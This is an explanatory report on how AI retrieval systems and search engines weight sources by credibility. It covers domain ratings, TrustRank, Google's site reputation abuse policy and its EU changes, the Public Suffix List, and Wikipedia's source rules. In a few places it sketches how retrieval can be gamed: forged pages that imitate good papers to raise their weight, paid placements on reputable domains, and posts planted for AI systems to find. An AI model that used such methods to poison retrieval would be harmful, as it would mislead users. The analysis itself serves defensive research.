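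NewsGuard says that the sources it rates account for about 95% of online engagement with news in nine countries. Both figures can be true because a few thousand popular outlets get most of the attention people give to news, but people also ask search engines about symptoms, software and shopping. Many of the best answers to those questions come from hospitals, manufacturers and hobbyists whose sites no news rater has examined.

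When four domains in five have no rating, the default weight given to unknown sources affects more of the results than all the ratings combined. A low default pushes down most of the web, and a high one lets in new hoax sites. Popularity data are much easier to get. Aral and colleagues found 78.8% of the ordinary domains and 76.7% of the AI Overview domains in a list of the million most visited, so a developer may be tempted to use popularity instead.

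Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited the 1,000 most popular websites more often than ordinary results did, but cited fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones. This is a reason not to treat popularity as a sign of credibility. However, the credibility finding covers only the fifth of domains that had ratings, and the researchers merged medium credibility with low, so an outlet that is merely inconsistent counts the same as a conspiracy site. They describe the differences as statistically significant, but in a sample this large even a small difference can be significant. The finding reasonably supports the conclusion that AI Overviews did not improve on ordinary search in this respect, but not that they are full of hoaxes.

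### Estimating the missing ratings

A program can estimate missing ratings from the links between websites. It starts with sites whose ratings it knows and passes some of their credit to the sites they link to, on the theory that reliable sites seldom link to hoaxes. But people also link to things because they are popular or to criticise them. In the data that Yao and colleagues used, social media sites had a higher average PageRank than government sites.

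Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tried a related method that uses similarity between documents instead of links. It adds to each document's credibility weight a share of the weights of its three nearest neighbours:

new weight = old weight + 0.10 × the sum of (similarity × neighbour's weight)

Suppose an AI-generated page with a weight of 0.30 closely imitates three peer-reviewed papers, each with a weight of 0.95 and a similarity of 0.80 to the page. Its new weight is 0.30 + 0.10 × 3 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.53, slightly more than the 0.50 that an ordinary blog starts with. The page gains credibility by resembling good work, which is what a competent forger would try to do. This weakness is in the formula itself, although the method made little difference on the small set of documents used to test it.

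Automated background checks look for evidence about the publisher itself. In the version Ge and colleagues used, a program collects ten of a site's headlines and its Wikipedia summary, then runs 42 Google searches about the site's owners, funding and record. A language model writes up the findings, and a second step turns that description into a rating of high, medium or low credibility. The ratings matched an existing set of human judgements about 70% of the time.

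Some of the mistakes affected answers. One model was asked whether the deficit had come down under Britain's Conservatives, and it answered no because the background check had described a critical website, Tax Research UK, as highly reliable. The dataset's answer, supported by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, was yes. The checks also search for a site's past credibility ratings, so they probably work best on sites that have already been rated, where they add least. There is little for 42 searches to find about a new or obscure site.

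### Do credibility weights improve answers?

Ge and colleagues built the CONFACT dataset to test whether information about sources helps when pages conflict. For example, pages from the BBC and Iran's Mehr News Agency disagreed about whether the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron. The dataset has 611 yes-or-no questions. For each one, GPT-4 judged that some of the top ten Google results supported a claim and others refuted it.

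They compared three ways of using ratings. In the first, the system removed low-credibility sources before ranking. In the second, it kept them but ranked each paragraph by relevance + 0.8 × credibility. In the third, it left the ranking alone and gave the model a written description of each source along with the text. They tested each method with expert ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, then added automated checks for the sources it had not rated. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three models that answered directly.

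| Use of the rating | Expert ratings only | With automated checks added |
|---|---|---|
| Remove low-rated sources | +0.1 | −2.2 |
| Add credibility to the ranking score | −3.0 | −0.9 |
| Describe the source to the model | +1.6 | +2.2 |

Changing the ranking made all three models less accurate, whichever ratings the system used. Ge and colleagues sensibly suggest that this happened because a credible page may not contain the evidence that settles the question, so promoting it can push out a page that does. They also argue that a single number loses too much information. A description might include the fact that a news agency belongs to a government with a stake in the story, which helps a model judge a specific claim but is lost in a score of 0.4.

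The automated checks did harm when the system used them to delete pages, but did none on average when it gave them to the model as descriptions. A model can weigh a doubtful description against the text, but it cannot recover a page that was wrongly deleted.

The gains are small, and the accuracy figures make all of the methods look better than they are. The right answer was "no" for 486 of the 611 questions, so a program that always answered "no" would score 79.5%, better than most of the combinations in the test. However, the pattern also appears on a measure that weights "yes" and "no" questions equally. With expert ratings, Mistral's score on that measure fell from 70.8 to 67.8 when the ranking included credibility, and rose to 73.1 when the model received descriptions. All three models are small and date from 2024. Stronger models may make better use of descriptions, but they would also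 do worse if the ranking kept the decisive page from them.

A health test by Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon in July 2026 looks more favourable to weights. They ran ten questions on subjects such as vaccine safety and cancer screening against 120 documents, and multiplied similarity by the weights they had set by hand. The share of the top five documents that were relevant (precision at five) rose from 0.48 to 0.72.

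That is a large gain, but relevance here meant being on the right topic, and the test did not measure whether answers became more accurate. There is no obvious reason why weighting documents by source would improve topical match. It probably did so because more of the on-topic documents in this collection happened to come from highly weighted types of source. A different collection might show no gain.

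The test also included ten false documents, which the researchers had written to resemble good answers. Credibility weights are supposed to keep such documents out of the top results, but they barely helped. Across the ten questions, the number of top-five places taken by false documents fell from 16 out of 50 (0.32) to 14 (0.28). Results improved on four questions, stayed the same on four and got worse on two. These conditions favored the weights, because every false document was correctly labeled as AI-generated or user-generated. When the researchers gave false documents the labels of more trustworthy sources, the weights were less able to keep them out.

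On four of the questions, the original weights raised precision from 0.50 to 0.80. When the researchers narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest weights from 0.65 to 0.25, precision rose only to 0.55. A developer therefore can't easily get the benefit without also pushing good blogs far down the list.

Learning from results may make that worse. In another experiment, the system raised the weights of source types that had supplied relevant documents. After ten questions, the weight for government sources had risen from 0.90 to 0.995, while blogs stayed at 0.50 because none had reached the top five. If a system never retrieves a source, it gets no evidence that could correct that source's weight.

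### One score for a whole newspaper

A domain rating gives every page on a site the same score, even though a newspaper's court reporter and its opinion columnists work under very different rules. NewsGuard, for example, gives points for labelling opinion clearly and checks factual statements in opinion pieces as well as in news, but it still gives the whole site a single score.

Suppose that 2% of the news articles on a site contain a serious error, compared with 20% of its opinion pieces, and that one article in ten is opinion. The site's average error rate is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. If a system retrieves an opinion piece, that average understates the risk by a factor of about five. A developer using Anthropic's tool could block a path such as example.com/opinion, but only if the site keeps its opinion pieces under one path.

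Analysts at the rating company Ad Fontes Media rate individual articles and programmes, and the company combines those scores into a weighted score for the source. The individual scores can show how much an outlet varies, but a retrieval system that receives only the combined score lacks that information.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they treated each source's credibility as fixed, though it can vary over time and by subject. For example, a new owner can change a site between yearly reviews.

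Even a true article from an excellent newspaper can mislead. If four in five people over 65 had the flu vaccine, and it cut their risk of hospital admission from 2% to 1%, then among 1,000 of them, 8 of the 800 vaccinated and 4 of the 200 unvaccinated would go to hospital. A newspaper could accurately report that two-thirds of the patients had been vaccinated. Someone who wanted to discredit the vaccine could share that article unaltered, and a retrieval system asked whether the vaccine works might cite it as evidence that it doesn't. NewsGuard's most heavily weighted criterion covers facts presented without essential context, but one such article would not change the site's score.

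A model can also reverse what a good source reported. Aral and colleagues give a University of Washington example in which Google's AI answer stated that women who had an abortion were four times more likely to develop an infection. In the study it referred to, the higher risk was in women who decided against an abortion. A perfect rating for the study's publisher would only have made the false answer look better supported.

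## What has web search learned about site-wide trust?

Search engines had to judge unrated websites long before AI systems did. No staff could rate the whole web, and many site owners were trying to fool the ranking. Engineers therefore looked for evidence that software could collect automatically, and found it in the links between sites.

### PageRank and TrustRank on a web of four sites

PageRank, which Google's founders developed in the 1990s, treats a link as an endorsement and gives more weight to links from sites with high scores. Suppose the web has only four sites. A hospital and a newspaper link to each other, and so do a shop that sells fake diet pills and a review site run by the shop's owner.

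Each site divides its score equally among the sites it links to. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, give the formula, with the usual value of 0.85 for the share of the score that comes through links:

PageRank = 0.85 × (shares received through links) + 0.15 ÷ (number of sites)

A computer starts all four sites at 0.25 and repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing. Here all four, including the pill shop and the hospital, stay at 0.25, because each site receives its partner's whole score, and 0.85 × 0.25 + 0.15 ÷ 4 = 0.25.

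TrustRank, which Gyöngyi and colleagues designed to fight spam, changes only the last term. Instead of spreading the 0.15 over every site, it gives all of it to a few "seed" sites that a person has checked. If an expert vets only the hospital, the scores become:

hospital = 0.85 × newspaper's score + 0.15

newspaper = 0.85 × hospital's score

The scores settle at 0.54 for the hospital and 0.46 for the newspaper. The pill shop and the review site get zero because no chain of links leads from the hospital to them.

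If the newspaper then sells a sponsored article that links to the pill shop, half of the newspaper's score goes to the shop, and the other half still goes to the hospital.

| Site | PageRank before | TrustRank before | PageRank after | TrustRank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Newspaper | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Pill shop | 0.25 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Review site | 0.25 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

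After one paid link, the pill shop outranks the hospital on both measures. The example exaggerates the danger because this newspaper splits its score between only two links, and the pill shop and review site pass whatever they receive back and forth. A real newspaper links to thousands of sites, so each gets a tiny share.

But the hospital's score fell by more than half although nobody changed a word on its website. Neither formula contains anything about what the pages say. If the hospital were wrong about a drug and the review site were right, every number in the table would be the same. (Google researchers later tried scoring sites by the accuracy of their facts, in a project called Knowledge-Based Trust.)

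### TrustRank on the real web

TrustRank depends on the assumption that good sites seldom link to bad ones. Gyöngyi and colleagues knew that spammers can get such links by posting them on unmoderated message boards or by building "honey pots", which offer something useful, such as copies of technical manuals, alongside hidden links to spam.

To test whether the assumption held well enough, they used the 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. They looked for seeds among sites whose links led to many others, examined 1,250 by hand and kept 178. An identifiable authority, such as a government, university or company, had to control each seed's contents, so the epidemiologist's own website would have had little chance of being chosen.

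They then sorted all the sites by PageRank into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total score, and checked 50 sampled sites from each. Almost 20% of the usable sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam. When they sorted the sites by TrustRank instead, the top five groups contained virtually no spam. This is a strong result from so few seeds, but one of the researchers judged all the sites himself and could have been biased.

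TrustRank worked less well further down its ranking. Keeping only the top ten TrustRank groups produced a set of sites that was 86% good, compared with 82% for the whole sample, and excluded 45% of the good sites. About 43% of all the sites had no incoming links, and TrustRank gave each of these a score of zero unless it was a seed, whether it was spam or a careful new website. A developer who treats a low TrustRank as evidence against a site therefore makes the same mistake as one who gives unknown sources the lowest weight.

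"Good" also meant only that a site was not spam. Gyöngyi and colleagues counted as good 13 sites that had no useful content and existed to receive clicks from banner ads. A site full of honest medical mistakes could also have counted as good, since its owner was not trying to deceive a search engine.

The choice of seeds also introduces bias. Wu, Goel and Davison argued in *Topical TrustRank* that a seed set may miss some subjects and that TrustRank favours larger communities. They proposed calculating trust separately for each topic and combining the scores. A site about beekeeping could then earn trust from respected beekeepers, even if no hospital or university linked to it.

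Gyöngyi and colleagues also left out 22 of the 1,000 sites in their sample because each hosted personal pages by many different people, so no single verdict fitted the whole site. They noted that rating pages instead would remove this problem.

### What Google's quality score contains

Google stopped relying on links alone long ago, and the US government's antitrust case against it made some of the details public. According to PPC Land, the court's September 2025 remedies decision cited testimony from James Allan, Google's computer science expert, that most of Google's quality signal comes from the web page itself. Search Engine Roundtable reported from the same decision that PageRank is one component of the quality score.

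The decision also helps distinguish the work of Google's human raters from its ranking. Raters score examples of search results, and Google uses those scores, along with 70 days of search logs, to train a ranking model called RankEmbed BERT. A rater who thinks a medical page is untrustworthy therefore does not directly lower that page's rank. The score is one training example among many, and it affects other pages only through what the model learns from it. So Google may ask its raters about qualities that its ranking system does not calculate.

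The website can still matter even if most of the quality signal comes from the page. Google says in its spam policies that it generally presumes a page, even a new one, matches the overall quality of the other pages on its domain. It also refers to "site-wide signals", which are ranking signals it computes for a whole website and applies to each page.

The presumption is reasonable because a new newspaper article has no links or clicks yet, so the newspaper's previous articles are the best available evidence about it. But the presumption also lets a page benefit from a reputation that comes from the site's other pages, and some publishers found they could sell that benefit.

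### Selling a good reputation

The search industry calls the practice "parasite SEO", after search engine optimisation, the craft of making pages rank higher. In Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam*, the example is a payday lender that pays a respected website to carry its pages. Google's objection is that both its users and its ranking systems then think they are dealing with the respected website. (A separate rule covers people who buy an expired domain for its old reputation.)

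Google announced a policy against what it called site reputation abuse in March 2024. It began enforcing the policy in the United States that May and in Europe the following January, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe* (2025). Human reviewers decided each case and could impose a "manual action", a penalty that lowered the offending section in search results or removed it.

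Publishers responded that they supervised their partners' content, so it was partly their own. Google rejected that defence in November 2024, saying that outside content placed on a site to exploit the site's ranking broke the policy no matter how closely the host was involved. Google also said that its systems try to detect sections that are independent of a site's main content or "starkly different" from it, and treat them as standalone sites. Such a section has not broken any rule, but it no longer gets a boost from the rest of the site.

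Suppose a search engine scores each page by averaging the page's quality with its site's reputation, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A casino guide with a quality of 0.3, on a newspaper site with a reputation of 0.9, scores 0.6. It outranks a better guide on a casino site, which scores 0.5 because its quality and its site's reputation are both 0.5. If the search engine instead treats the newspaper's casino section as a separate site with a reputation of 0.3, the newspaper's guide scores 0.3 and ranks below the better one.

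A penalty would have much the same effect on the casino guide. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, points out that the two methods may put a page in the same place, although a penalty pushes it down and treating its section as a standalone site only removes the benefit of the host's reputation. The results differ for a good section. An excellent set of product reviews, with a quality and a reputation of 0.8, would still score 0.8 as a standalone site, but a penalty would lower its score.

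### From the domain to the publisher

To enforce the policy, Google had to decide which pages hosted on a site were really part of it. At first, this depended on whether the publisher employed the writer. According to Search Engine Land's *Navigating Google's site reputation abuse policy*, Danny Sullivan, then Google's liaison to the search industry, told publishers in London that freelancers counted as third parties even if they worked in the publisher's office and its editors assigned and edited their articles.

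The policy did not ban freelance work in itself, but a business publisher known for its staff's financial reporting could violate it by hiring a freelancer to cover gaming. Its own staff could write the same articles without breaking the policy. The rule made some sense as a way to protect a reputation that staff had earned, but it was an odd test of credibility, because the same text, checked by the same editor, could pass or fail depending on the writer's contract. Google had once encouraged authors to identify themselves with special markup, but it applied its penalties to the site and not to the writer. A freelancer whose article led to a penalty on one site was not penalized for work published elsewhere.

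Under Google's current policy, reviewers instead ask whether the host has contributed enough, through editorial oversight or other input, for the content to count as part of its site. They consider several factors, none decisive on its own: whether the section looks like the rest of the site, whether it meets the same standard, whether anyone takes responsibility for it, and whether nearly identical content appears on other sites.

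One of Google's examples is an unsigned article about CBD oil on a famous business site. The article copies its text from an online marketplace, and no menu on the site links to it. Google would probably act against that article. If a news site started a cooking section by a named freelancer, Google would probably leave it alone as long as the interviews were original and the news site clearly took editorial responsibility, even if the freelancer also wrote for other publishers. Under the rule Sullivan described, a new section by a freelancer was at much greater risk.

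In 2024, Google did not accept a host's oversight as a defence, but by 2026 it had made oversight central to its policy. The change implies that a shared domain is some evidence that the same people stand behind two pages, but weak evidence when the owner rents out space on the site. Google's reviewers now try to establish whether a publisher stands behind the page. As of 2025, Google still relied on people, not software, to judge violations of this policy.

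### The publishers' complaint

The policy threatened a normal source of income for many publishers. News sites commonly carry sponsored sections, as well as reviews that earn a commission when readers buy something. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, notes that a manual action could remove one of these sections from search almost overnight.

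In November 2025 the European Commission opened a Digital Markets Act investigation into Google's anti-spam policy. The Act, an EU law that regulates the largest online platforms, requires Google to give publishers "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" conditions. According to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025), the Commission thought the policy appeared to affect a common and legitimate way for publishers to make money. The Current reported that the Commission had seen signs that Google was pushing pages with commercial content so far down in search results that they became effectively invisible.

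Google called the investigation misguided. It argued that paid placements displace smaller sites that compete using their own work, and said that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim against the policy.

Both sides had reasonable arguments, partly because they were thinking of different pages. A payday lender that disguises its pages with a newspaper's name deceives readers, while a clearly labelled coupon section that the newspaper helps to edit mostly does not. A rule that ignored the newspaper's oversight was bound to treat the two too similarly.

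Google offered the Commission changes in May 2026 and announced a new arrangement in August. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) explains that manual actions under the policy stopped affecting results on August 30 for people searching in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead separate the affected section from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. The penalties continue elsewhere, so the same page could rank higher in Berlin than in Boston. Eligible sites whose reconsideration requests fail can also take the dispute to mediation.

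A Commission spokesman welcomed what he called the "repeal" of the policy, according to The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). "Repeal" overstates the change, since Google can still separate a section of a European publisher's site, and that section can then lose the benefit of the site's reputation. The Commission said it would monitor whether the new arrangement complies with the law, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. It had aimed to finish the investigation within a year, but does not appear to have formally closed it.

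### What carries over to AI answers

An AI retrieval system that weights pages by domain is open to the same abuse. Under the weights that Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon set by hand, the epidemiologist's paragraphs scored more than twice as high in a newspaper as on an unknown site. A payday lender could get the same advantage by paying the newspaper to publish its text, without improving the text itself. Google evidently expects such attempts, since it now counts trying to manipulate the AI-written responses in its search results as spam.

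Part of Google's remedy carries over too. A developer could give a newspaper's sponsored section its own weight, or treat it as unknown, instead of letting it inherit the newspaper's weight. Google's check for the same text on other sites would be even more useful to an AI system than to a search engine, since Schuster and colleagues found that repetition could outweigh a model's preference for a better source. But most developers have no team of reviewers to decide which sections a publisher edits itself.

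A web page's disclosures can easily be lost in an AI answer. Google accepts a well-run coupon section partly because its readers can see that the content is commercial and who is responsible for it. Those notices are on the page for anyone who arrives from a search engine, but an AI answer shows them only if the retrieval system extracts them and the model includes them. A sentence from an advertisement can therefore appear beside one from a news report, distinguished only by two links to the same newspaper.

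Ranking mistakes also tend to do less harm in a search engine than in an AI system. If a search engine ranks a sponsored page third, the user still sees nine other results and may notice that they disagree with it. An AI system may read only five pages, and it combines them into one answer before the user sees any of them. It may also draw on a smaller pool of sites. According to Tech Policy Press, the 2025 remedies decision suggests that a language model needs only a limited set of high-quality websites to support its answers. The article cites FastSearch, the system that Google uses to supply its Gemini models. A patient user can still find a low-ranked site in ordinary search, but a site outside the smaller pool cannot contribute to the AI system's answer.

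AI systems need more from trust scores than search engines do. Gyöngyi and colleagues defined an ideal trust score as the probability that a site is good, so if 100 sites each scored 0.7, 70 of them would be good. They considered this very hard to achieve and aimed mainly to put sites in the right order. TrustRank scores cannot be such probabilities, because the scores of all the sites on the web add up to no more than 1. This hardly matters to a search engine, which only has to put pages in order. A system that writes an answer also has to decide whether the best page it found is good enough to repeat as fact, and it cannot tell that from a ranking.

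## What happens on platforms where anyone can publish?

A site-wide credibility score is less reliable for a platform than for a newspaper, because no single editor oversees the doctors, novelists and conspiracy theorists who publish on Substack. Medium, YouTube, Reddit and LinkedIn are just as mixed. These companies remove some posts that break their rules, but leaving a post up doesn't mean they have judged it to be true. Scientists often share papers on arXiv before peer review. Its moderators reject some unsuitable submissions but don't referee the rest.

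A platform's average accuracy can be correct but of little use for judging individual writers. Suppose 80% of the claims in a newspaper are true, and the same is true of a platform. If the newspaper's writers range from 75% to 85%, the average is within 5 points for each of them, but if the platform's writers range from 20% to 99%, it overrates the worst by 60 points and underrates the best by 19.

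### What audits leave out

Some researchers who audit search engines with domain ratings avoid this problem by excluding platforms. In *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+ Polarization*, Rönnback, Emmery and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1.5 million results from Google, Bing, Yandex and Mojeek, and used NewsGuard's ratings to analyse the 561,317 results from Britain, France and Germany. They excluded every platform domain because one score may not be valid for a site as varied as YouTube, Facebook or X. Rating each page separately would have solved the problem, but they considered that infeasible for millions of addresses.

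Excluding platforms was sensible, but it limits what the audit can show. Rönnback and colleagues found that Yandex and Mojeek returned over eight times as many low-credibility results as Google and Bing, but this comparison omits results from platforms such as YouTube and Facebook. If 30 of 100 results come from platforms, and 7 of the other 70 come from low-credibility sites, the measured share of low-credibility results would be 10%. The true share could be anywhere from 7%, if all the platform pages are credible, to 37%, if none are.

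Audits of AI search have a similar gap. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025), Zhang, Ye and colleagues put 55,936 queries to six AI search services, including ChatGPT and Perplexity, and to ordinary Google and Bing search. They took their credibility ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which they note covers only news websites.

Other results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI search often cites sites that ordinary search results would not have shown. Of all the domains they collected, 37% appeared only in AI search. The AI services also tended to cite less popular domains, whereas Aral and colleagues found that Google's AI Overviews favoured the 1,000 most popular sites. Both findings may be right, since the two teams studied different products and measured popularity differently. Zhang and colleagues gathered their queries in July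 and August 2025, and companies have since replaced several of the models.

None of these figures gives the share of citations that go to hosting platforms, and that share is hard to measure. A count by domain merges all the newsletters at Substack's default addresses into one entry and misses the Substack newsletters that use their own domains. It also counts a YouTube link the same way whether it leads to a hospital's lecture or a supplement seller's advertisement. Researchers would have to sort the citations by account before they could use the count to assess credibility.

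### From an address to an account

To rate anything smaller than a platform, a retrieval system has to work out who controls each page. In a Substack URL, the writer's name normally comes before the domain, as in name.substack.com, while in a Medium URL it usually comes after, as in medium.com/@name. A programmer can write a simple rule to extract the name from either.

Addresses on other platforms are less helpful for identifying the author. A Reddit post's address normally names the community, such as a forum for nurses, but not the person who wrote the post. A YouTube video's address contains a code, and an arXiv paper's contains a number, so the system has to find the channel or the authors on the page or request them from the platform's database. If a writer connects her Substack newsletter to her own domain, the address identifies her but no longer shows that Substack hosts the newsletter.

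Even when a system identifies the right account, that account may not belong to the author. A stranger might upload a recording of the epidemiologist's lecture, for example, so that her claims appear on the stranger's channel. Some Substack newsletters are small newsrooms with several writers and an editor, so the subdomain identifies the publisher, and the system would still have to look for a byline to identify the writer. NewsGuard's chatbot already draws on some individual Substack newsletters, which shows that human raters can assess individual newsletters rather than Substack as a whole.

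### The Public Suffix List

Software that groups pages by website often relies on the Public Suffix List, which volunteers maintain. A public suffix is an ending under which people can register names directly, such as com or co.uk. No algorithm can identify these endings, because each registry sets its own rules. A program that kept only the last two parts of every address would correctly reduce news.example.com to example.com, but would treat thousands of unrelated British companies as one website called co.uk.

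Browsers use the list mainly to control cookies, the small pieces of data that websites store on a user's computer. Without it, one company under co.uk could set a cookie that the browser would send to all the others. Some tools for building web crawlers also use the list, so its boundaries can affect a search index before anyone assesses credibility.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, defines a registered domain as the public suffix plus the part of the address immediately before it. A program finds the suffix by looking for the longest ending on the list that matches the address. For www.example.co.uk, the public suffix is co.uk, so the registered domain is example.co.uk.

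The Public Suffix List also has a private section for companies that give subdomains to customers who have no reason to trust one another. It includes the website host GitHub Pages (github.io), Google's Blogger (blogspot.com) and the Japanese service Hatena Blog. Domain owners decide whether to apply. Substack and LinkedIn are not on the list, according to *How ChatGPT Uses the Public Suffix List to Treat Domains & Subdomains Differently* (Yesilyurt, 2025).

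If the epidemiologist published her finding in six places, a program using the list would group her pages as follows.

| Where she publishes | Form of the address | Registered domain | Who shares her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| National newspaper | example.co.uk/health/story | example.co.uk | The newspaper's other writers |
| Substack, default address | name.substack.com/p/story | substack.com | Every writer at a default Substack address |
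| Medium | medium.com/@name/story | medium.com | Every writer at a Medium address |
| YouTube | youtube.com/watch, then a code | youtube.com | Every channel |
| GitHub Pages | name.github.io/story | name.github.io | Nobody |
| Her own domain | name.com/story | name.com | Nobody |

A writer whose Substack and GitHub addresses look almost the same shares a credibility score with strangers on Substack but has her own on GitHub. This is because GitHub's domain is on a list designed for cookies and Substack's isn't. The difference doesn't depend on her or on the quality of either service.

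A platform can have good reasons to stay off the list. An older copy of the application form, preserved in Google's *mirroring publicsuffix/list*, warns applicants that a listing could break cookies on their own website and that removing an entry may take a long time. Substack lets readers stay logged in across newsletters, which may be one reason it hasn't joined. The same copy says the volunteers may reject projects with fewer than 2,000 stakeholders, so a small host that applied might not get in.

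Coverage also changes over time. *History of the Public Suffix List* recounts that the maintainers added Blogger and then removed it for two years. A January 2026 update added a section for the website builder Wix, according to a release note from the Cygwin software project, *Updated* (2026). A developer who never updates their copy of the list will therefore group some writers wrongly.

Yesilyurt, who researches how websites appear in AI search, found references to the list in the browser code of ChatGPT's website. He argues that posts on Medium may build Medium's authority instead of the writer's. That could be true, but this code is better evidence of how ChatGPT groups and displays links than of how OpenAI ranks them. Yesilyurt also suggests that AI systems may group everything under github.io together, although the list exists to keep such subdomains separate.

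The list also can't group sites run by the same publisher or person. The BBC publishes at both bbc.com and bbc.co.uk, which count as two sites, and one person can open several sites on GitHub Pages. A developer who wants to rate writers therefore needs both the list and a hand-made table of the big platforms, with a rule for finding the account on each.

### When the domain is the author

When an epidemiologist hosts her own newsletter, a score for her domain is a score for her, but there is probably nothing to base it on. News raters have not examined the site, few other sites link to it, and it may have only four pages, all a few months old.

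An established author can also appear to have a short history. If the epidemiologist moves six years of Substack posts to her own domain, a system that looks only at the address will treat her archive as a new site. Under the weights that Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon set by hand, her posts could fall from 0.50, as a blog, to 0.35, as an unknown source, when she moves. A developer could avoid some of this by following the redirects from her old address, if she has set them up.

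When a site has no history, the system needs a default score. This could be the average for all rated sites, a low score that makes new sites prove themselves, or the average for the site's platform. A self-hosted newsletter has no shared platform, so the nearest equivalent is the average for similar newsletters.

In a hypothetical set of 100 unrated newsletters, 20 are by experts whose claims are right 95% of the time, 50 are by ordinary writers who are right 80% of the time, and 30 are by unreliable writers who are right 40% of the time. Their average accuracy is 0.20 × 95 + 0.50 × 80 + 0.30 × 40 = 71%. If rated sites are right 85% of the time on average, the three defaults produce the following errors, in percentage points.

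| Default | Experts | Ordinary writers | Unreliable writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (85%) | −10 | +5 | +45 |
| Low (35%) | −60 | −45 | −5 |
| Average for similar newsletters (71%) | −24 | −9 | +31 |

The neutral default harms users who read the unreliable newsletters' claims in an answer. It also rewards anyone who escapes a bad rating by buying a new domain. The low default protects users from those writers but underrates everyone, including the unreliable writers. It most harms experts and the users whose questions only those experts have answered. The average for similar newsletters is the only one of the three options whose errors cancel out across the group, although it still underrates the experts by 24 points.

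That average is also the hardest to obtain, because somebody has to check a sample of claims from newsletters like these. The result depends on which newsletters count as similar. An average for signed health newsletters would probably be much higher than one for all new domains, which would include a lot of spam.

Developers can also set a default by accident. If a program multiplies similarity by a credibility weight but skips that step when a site has no rating, an unrated page keeps its full similarity score. This gives the page an effective weight of 1, which is more than Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon give to peer-reviewed papers.

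The best default credibility rating for an unknown site probably depends on the question. The system loses little by starting with a low rating when the question is about a drug dose, because hospitals and regulators have published answers. But if the question is about a fault in an old dishwasher, the best page may well be on a repairer's new website, and a low default could remove the only useful answer.

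### How Wikipedia's editors handle it

Wikipedia faced the same problem before AI search existed, because its volunteer editors must decide which pages can support a statement in an article. In 2018, editors of the English edition began a list of sources they had repeatedly argued about. They rate most sources on this "perennial sources" list as generally reliable, marginally reliable or generally unreliable. They generally prohibit the use of some sources, which they call "deprecated", and have put some on a spam blacklist.

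The editors generally treat sites built from user-generated content as unreliable, which is close to a platform-level penalty. But the list isn't meant as a set of approved and banned websites, and editors often divide a domain when one rating doesn't fit. They divided the technology site CNET by date. They rate it generally reliable until October 2020, when a new owner took over, and reached no consensus on the following two years. From November 2022 they rate it generally unreliable, because it had begun publishing error-filled articles written by AI. They divided the *New York Post* by subject and are less strict about its entertainment coverage than about its other news.

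Wikipedia's editors treat *Forbes* articles by staff as generally reliable and those by outside contributors as generally unreliable, because contributors publish with little editorial oversight. Both kinds of article appear on the same domain, so a system that gave the domain one score would overrate the contributors or underrate the staff, and probably do both. To follow Wikipedia's rule, the system would have to read the label beside each byline.

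Wikipedia also makes an exception for self-published work by established experts. Editors may cite a blog or newsletter if its author is a recognised expert on the subject and independent, reliable publications have already published the author's work in that field. They may not use such work as a source about other living people, however expert the author is.

If medical journals have published an epidemiologist's work on vaccines, an editor could cite her finding whether she posted it on Substack or on her own domain. Her newsletter on interest rates would not qualify, and neither would an equally careful newsletter by a newcomer whom no journal had published. This exception for published experts depends on earlier decisions by publishers, although it looks like trust in an individual. That makes it easier to apply than a judgement of how often she has been right, which would require her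 track record. It also excludes capable people who have never needed a publisher.

An AI system could copy these rules more easily than the public, often lengthy discussions that produced them. In 2024, 120 editors spent two months discussing the reliability of one organisation, the Anti-Defamation League. They concluded that it was generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict but generally reliable on other subjects, including extremism in the United States. A retrieval system has seconds to judge a page, and most of the newsletters it finds will never be discussed by that many people.

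### Should the platform count against the writer?

There is a good case for some penalty. Nobody checks a post before it appears, and anyone can open a free account in minutes. A newspaper that prints a serious falsehood may lose subscribers or face a lawsuit, while the owner of an anonymous account can delete it and open another. Free accounts also make it easier to plant posts for AI systems to find. For an account with two posts and no real name, the platform's average may be the best evidence available, so a low score would be a fair estimate.

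The case against a penalty is that it also falls on authors who are more reliable than the platform's average. Some experts publish only on a platform, perhaps because they have left a newspaper or because their subject is too narrow for one. Others publish there first, as a scientist might by posting a paper on arXiv months before a journal accepts the same text. Suppose a system classes the arXiv version as user-generated, with a weight of 0.40, and the journal version as peer-reviewed, with a weight of 0.95. The paper's score then more than doubles on publication. Some increase is right, because referees have read the paper, but such a large one is hard to justify when the text hasn't changed.

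When a health ministry posts a video on its official YouTube account, the ministry is the publisher and YouTube only delivers the file. A system that penalizes YouTube would therefore lower the score of a source it would trust on the ministry's own website. In Khan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1-Nano did something similar to Associated Press Fact Check's account on X.

For questions about obscure products or rare side effects, a ranking penalty is much safer than a block. If every page that the first search finds comes from Reddit, multiplying all their scores by 0.40 leaves their order unchanged, and the model still reads the best ones. Blocking Reddit, or requiring a minimum score, would leave the model with nothing to read. The penalty changes the order only when the search also finds a page from a higher-rated type of source.

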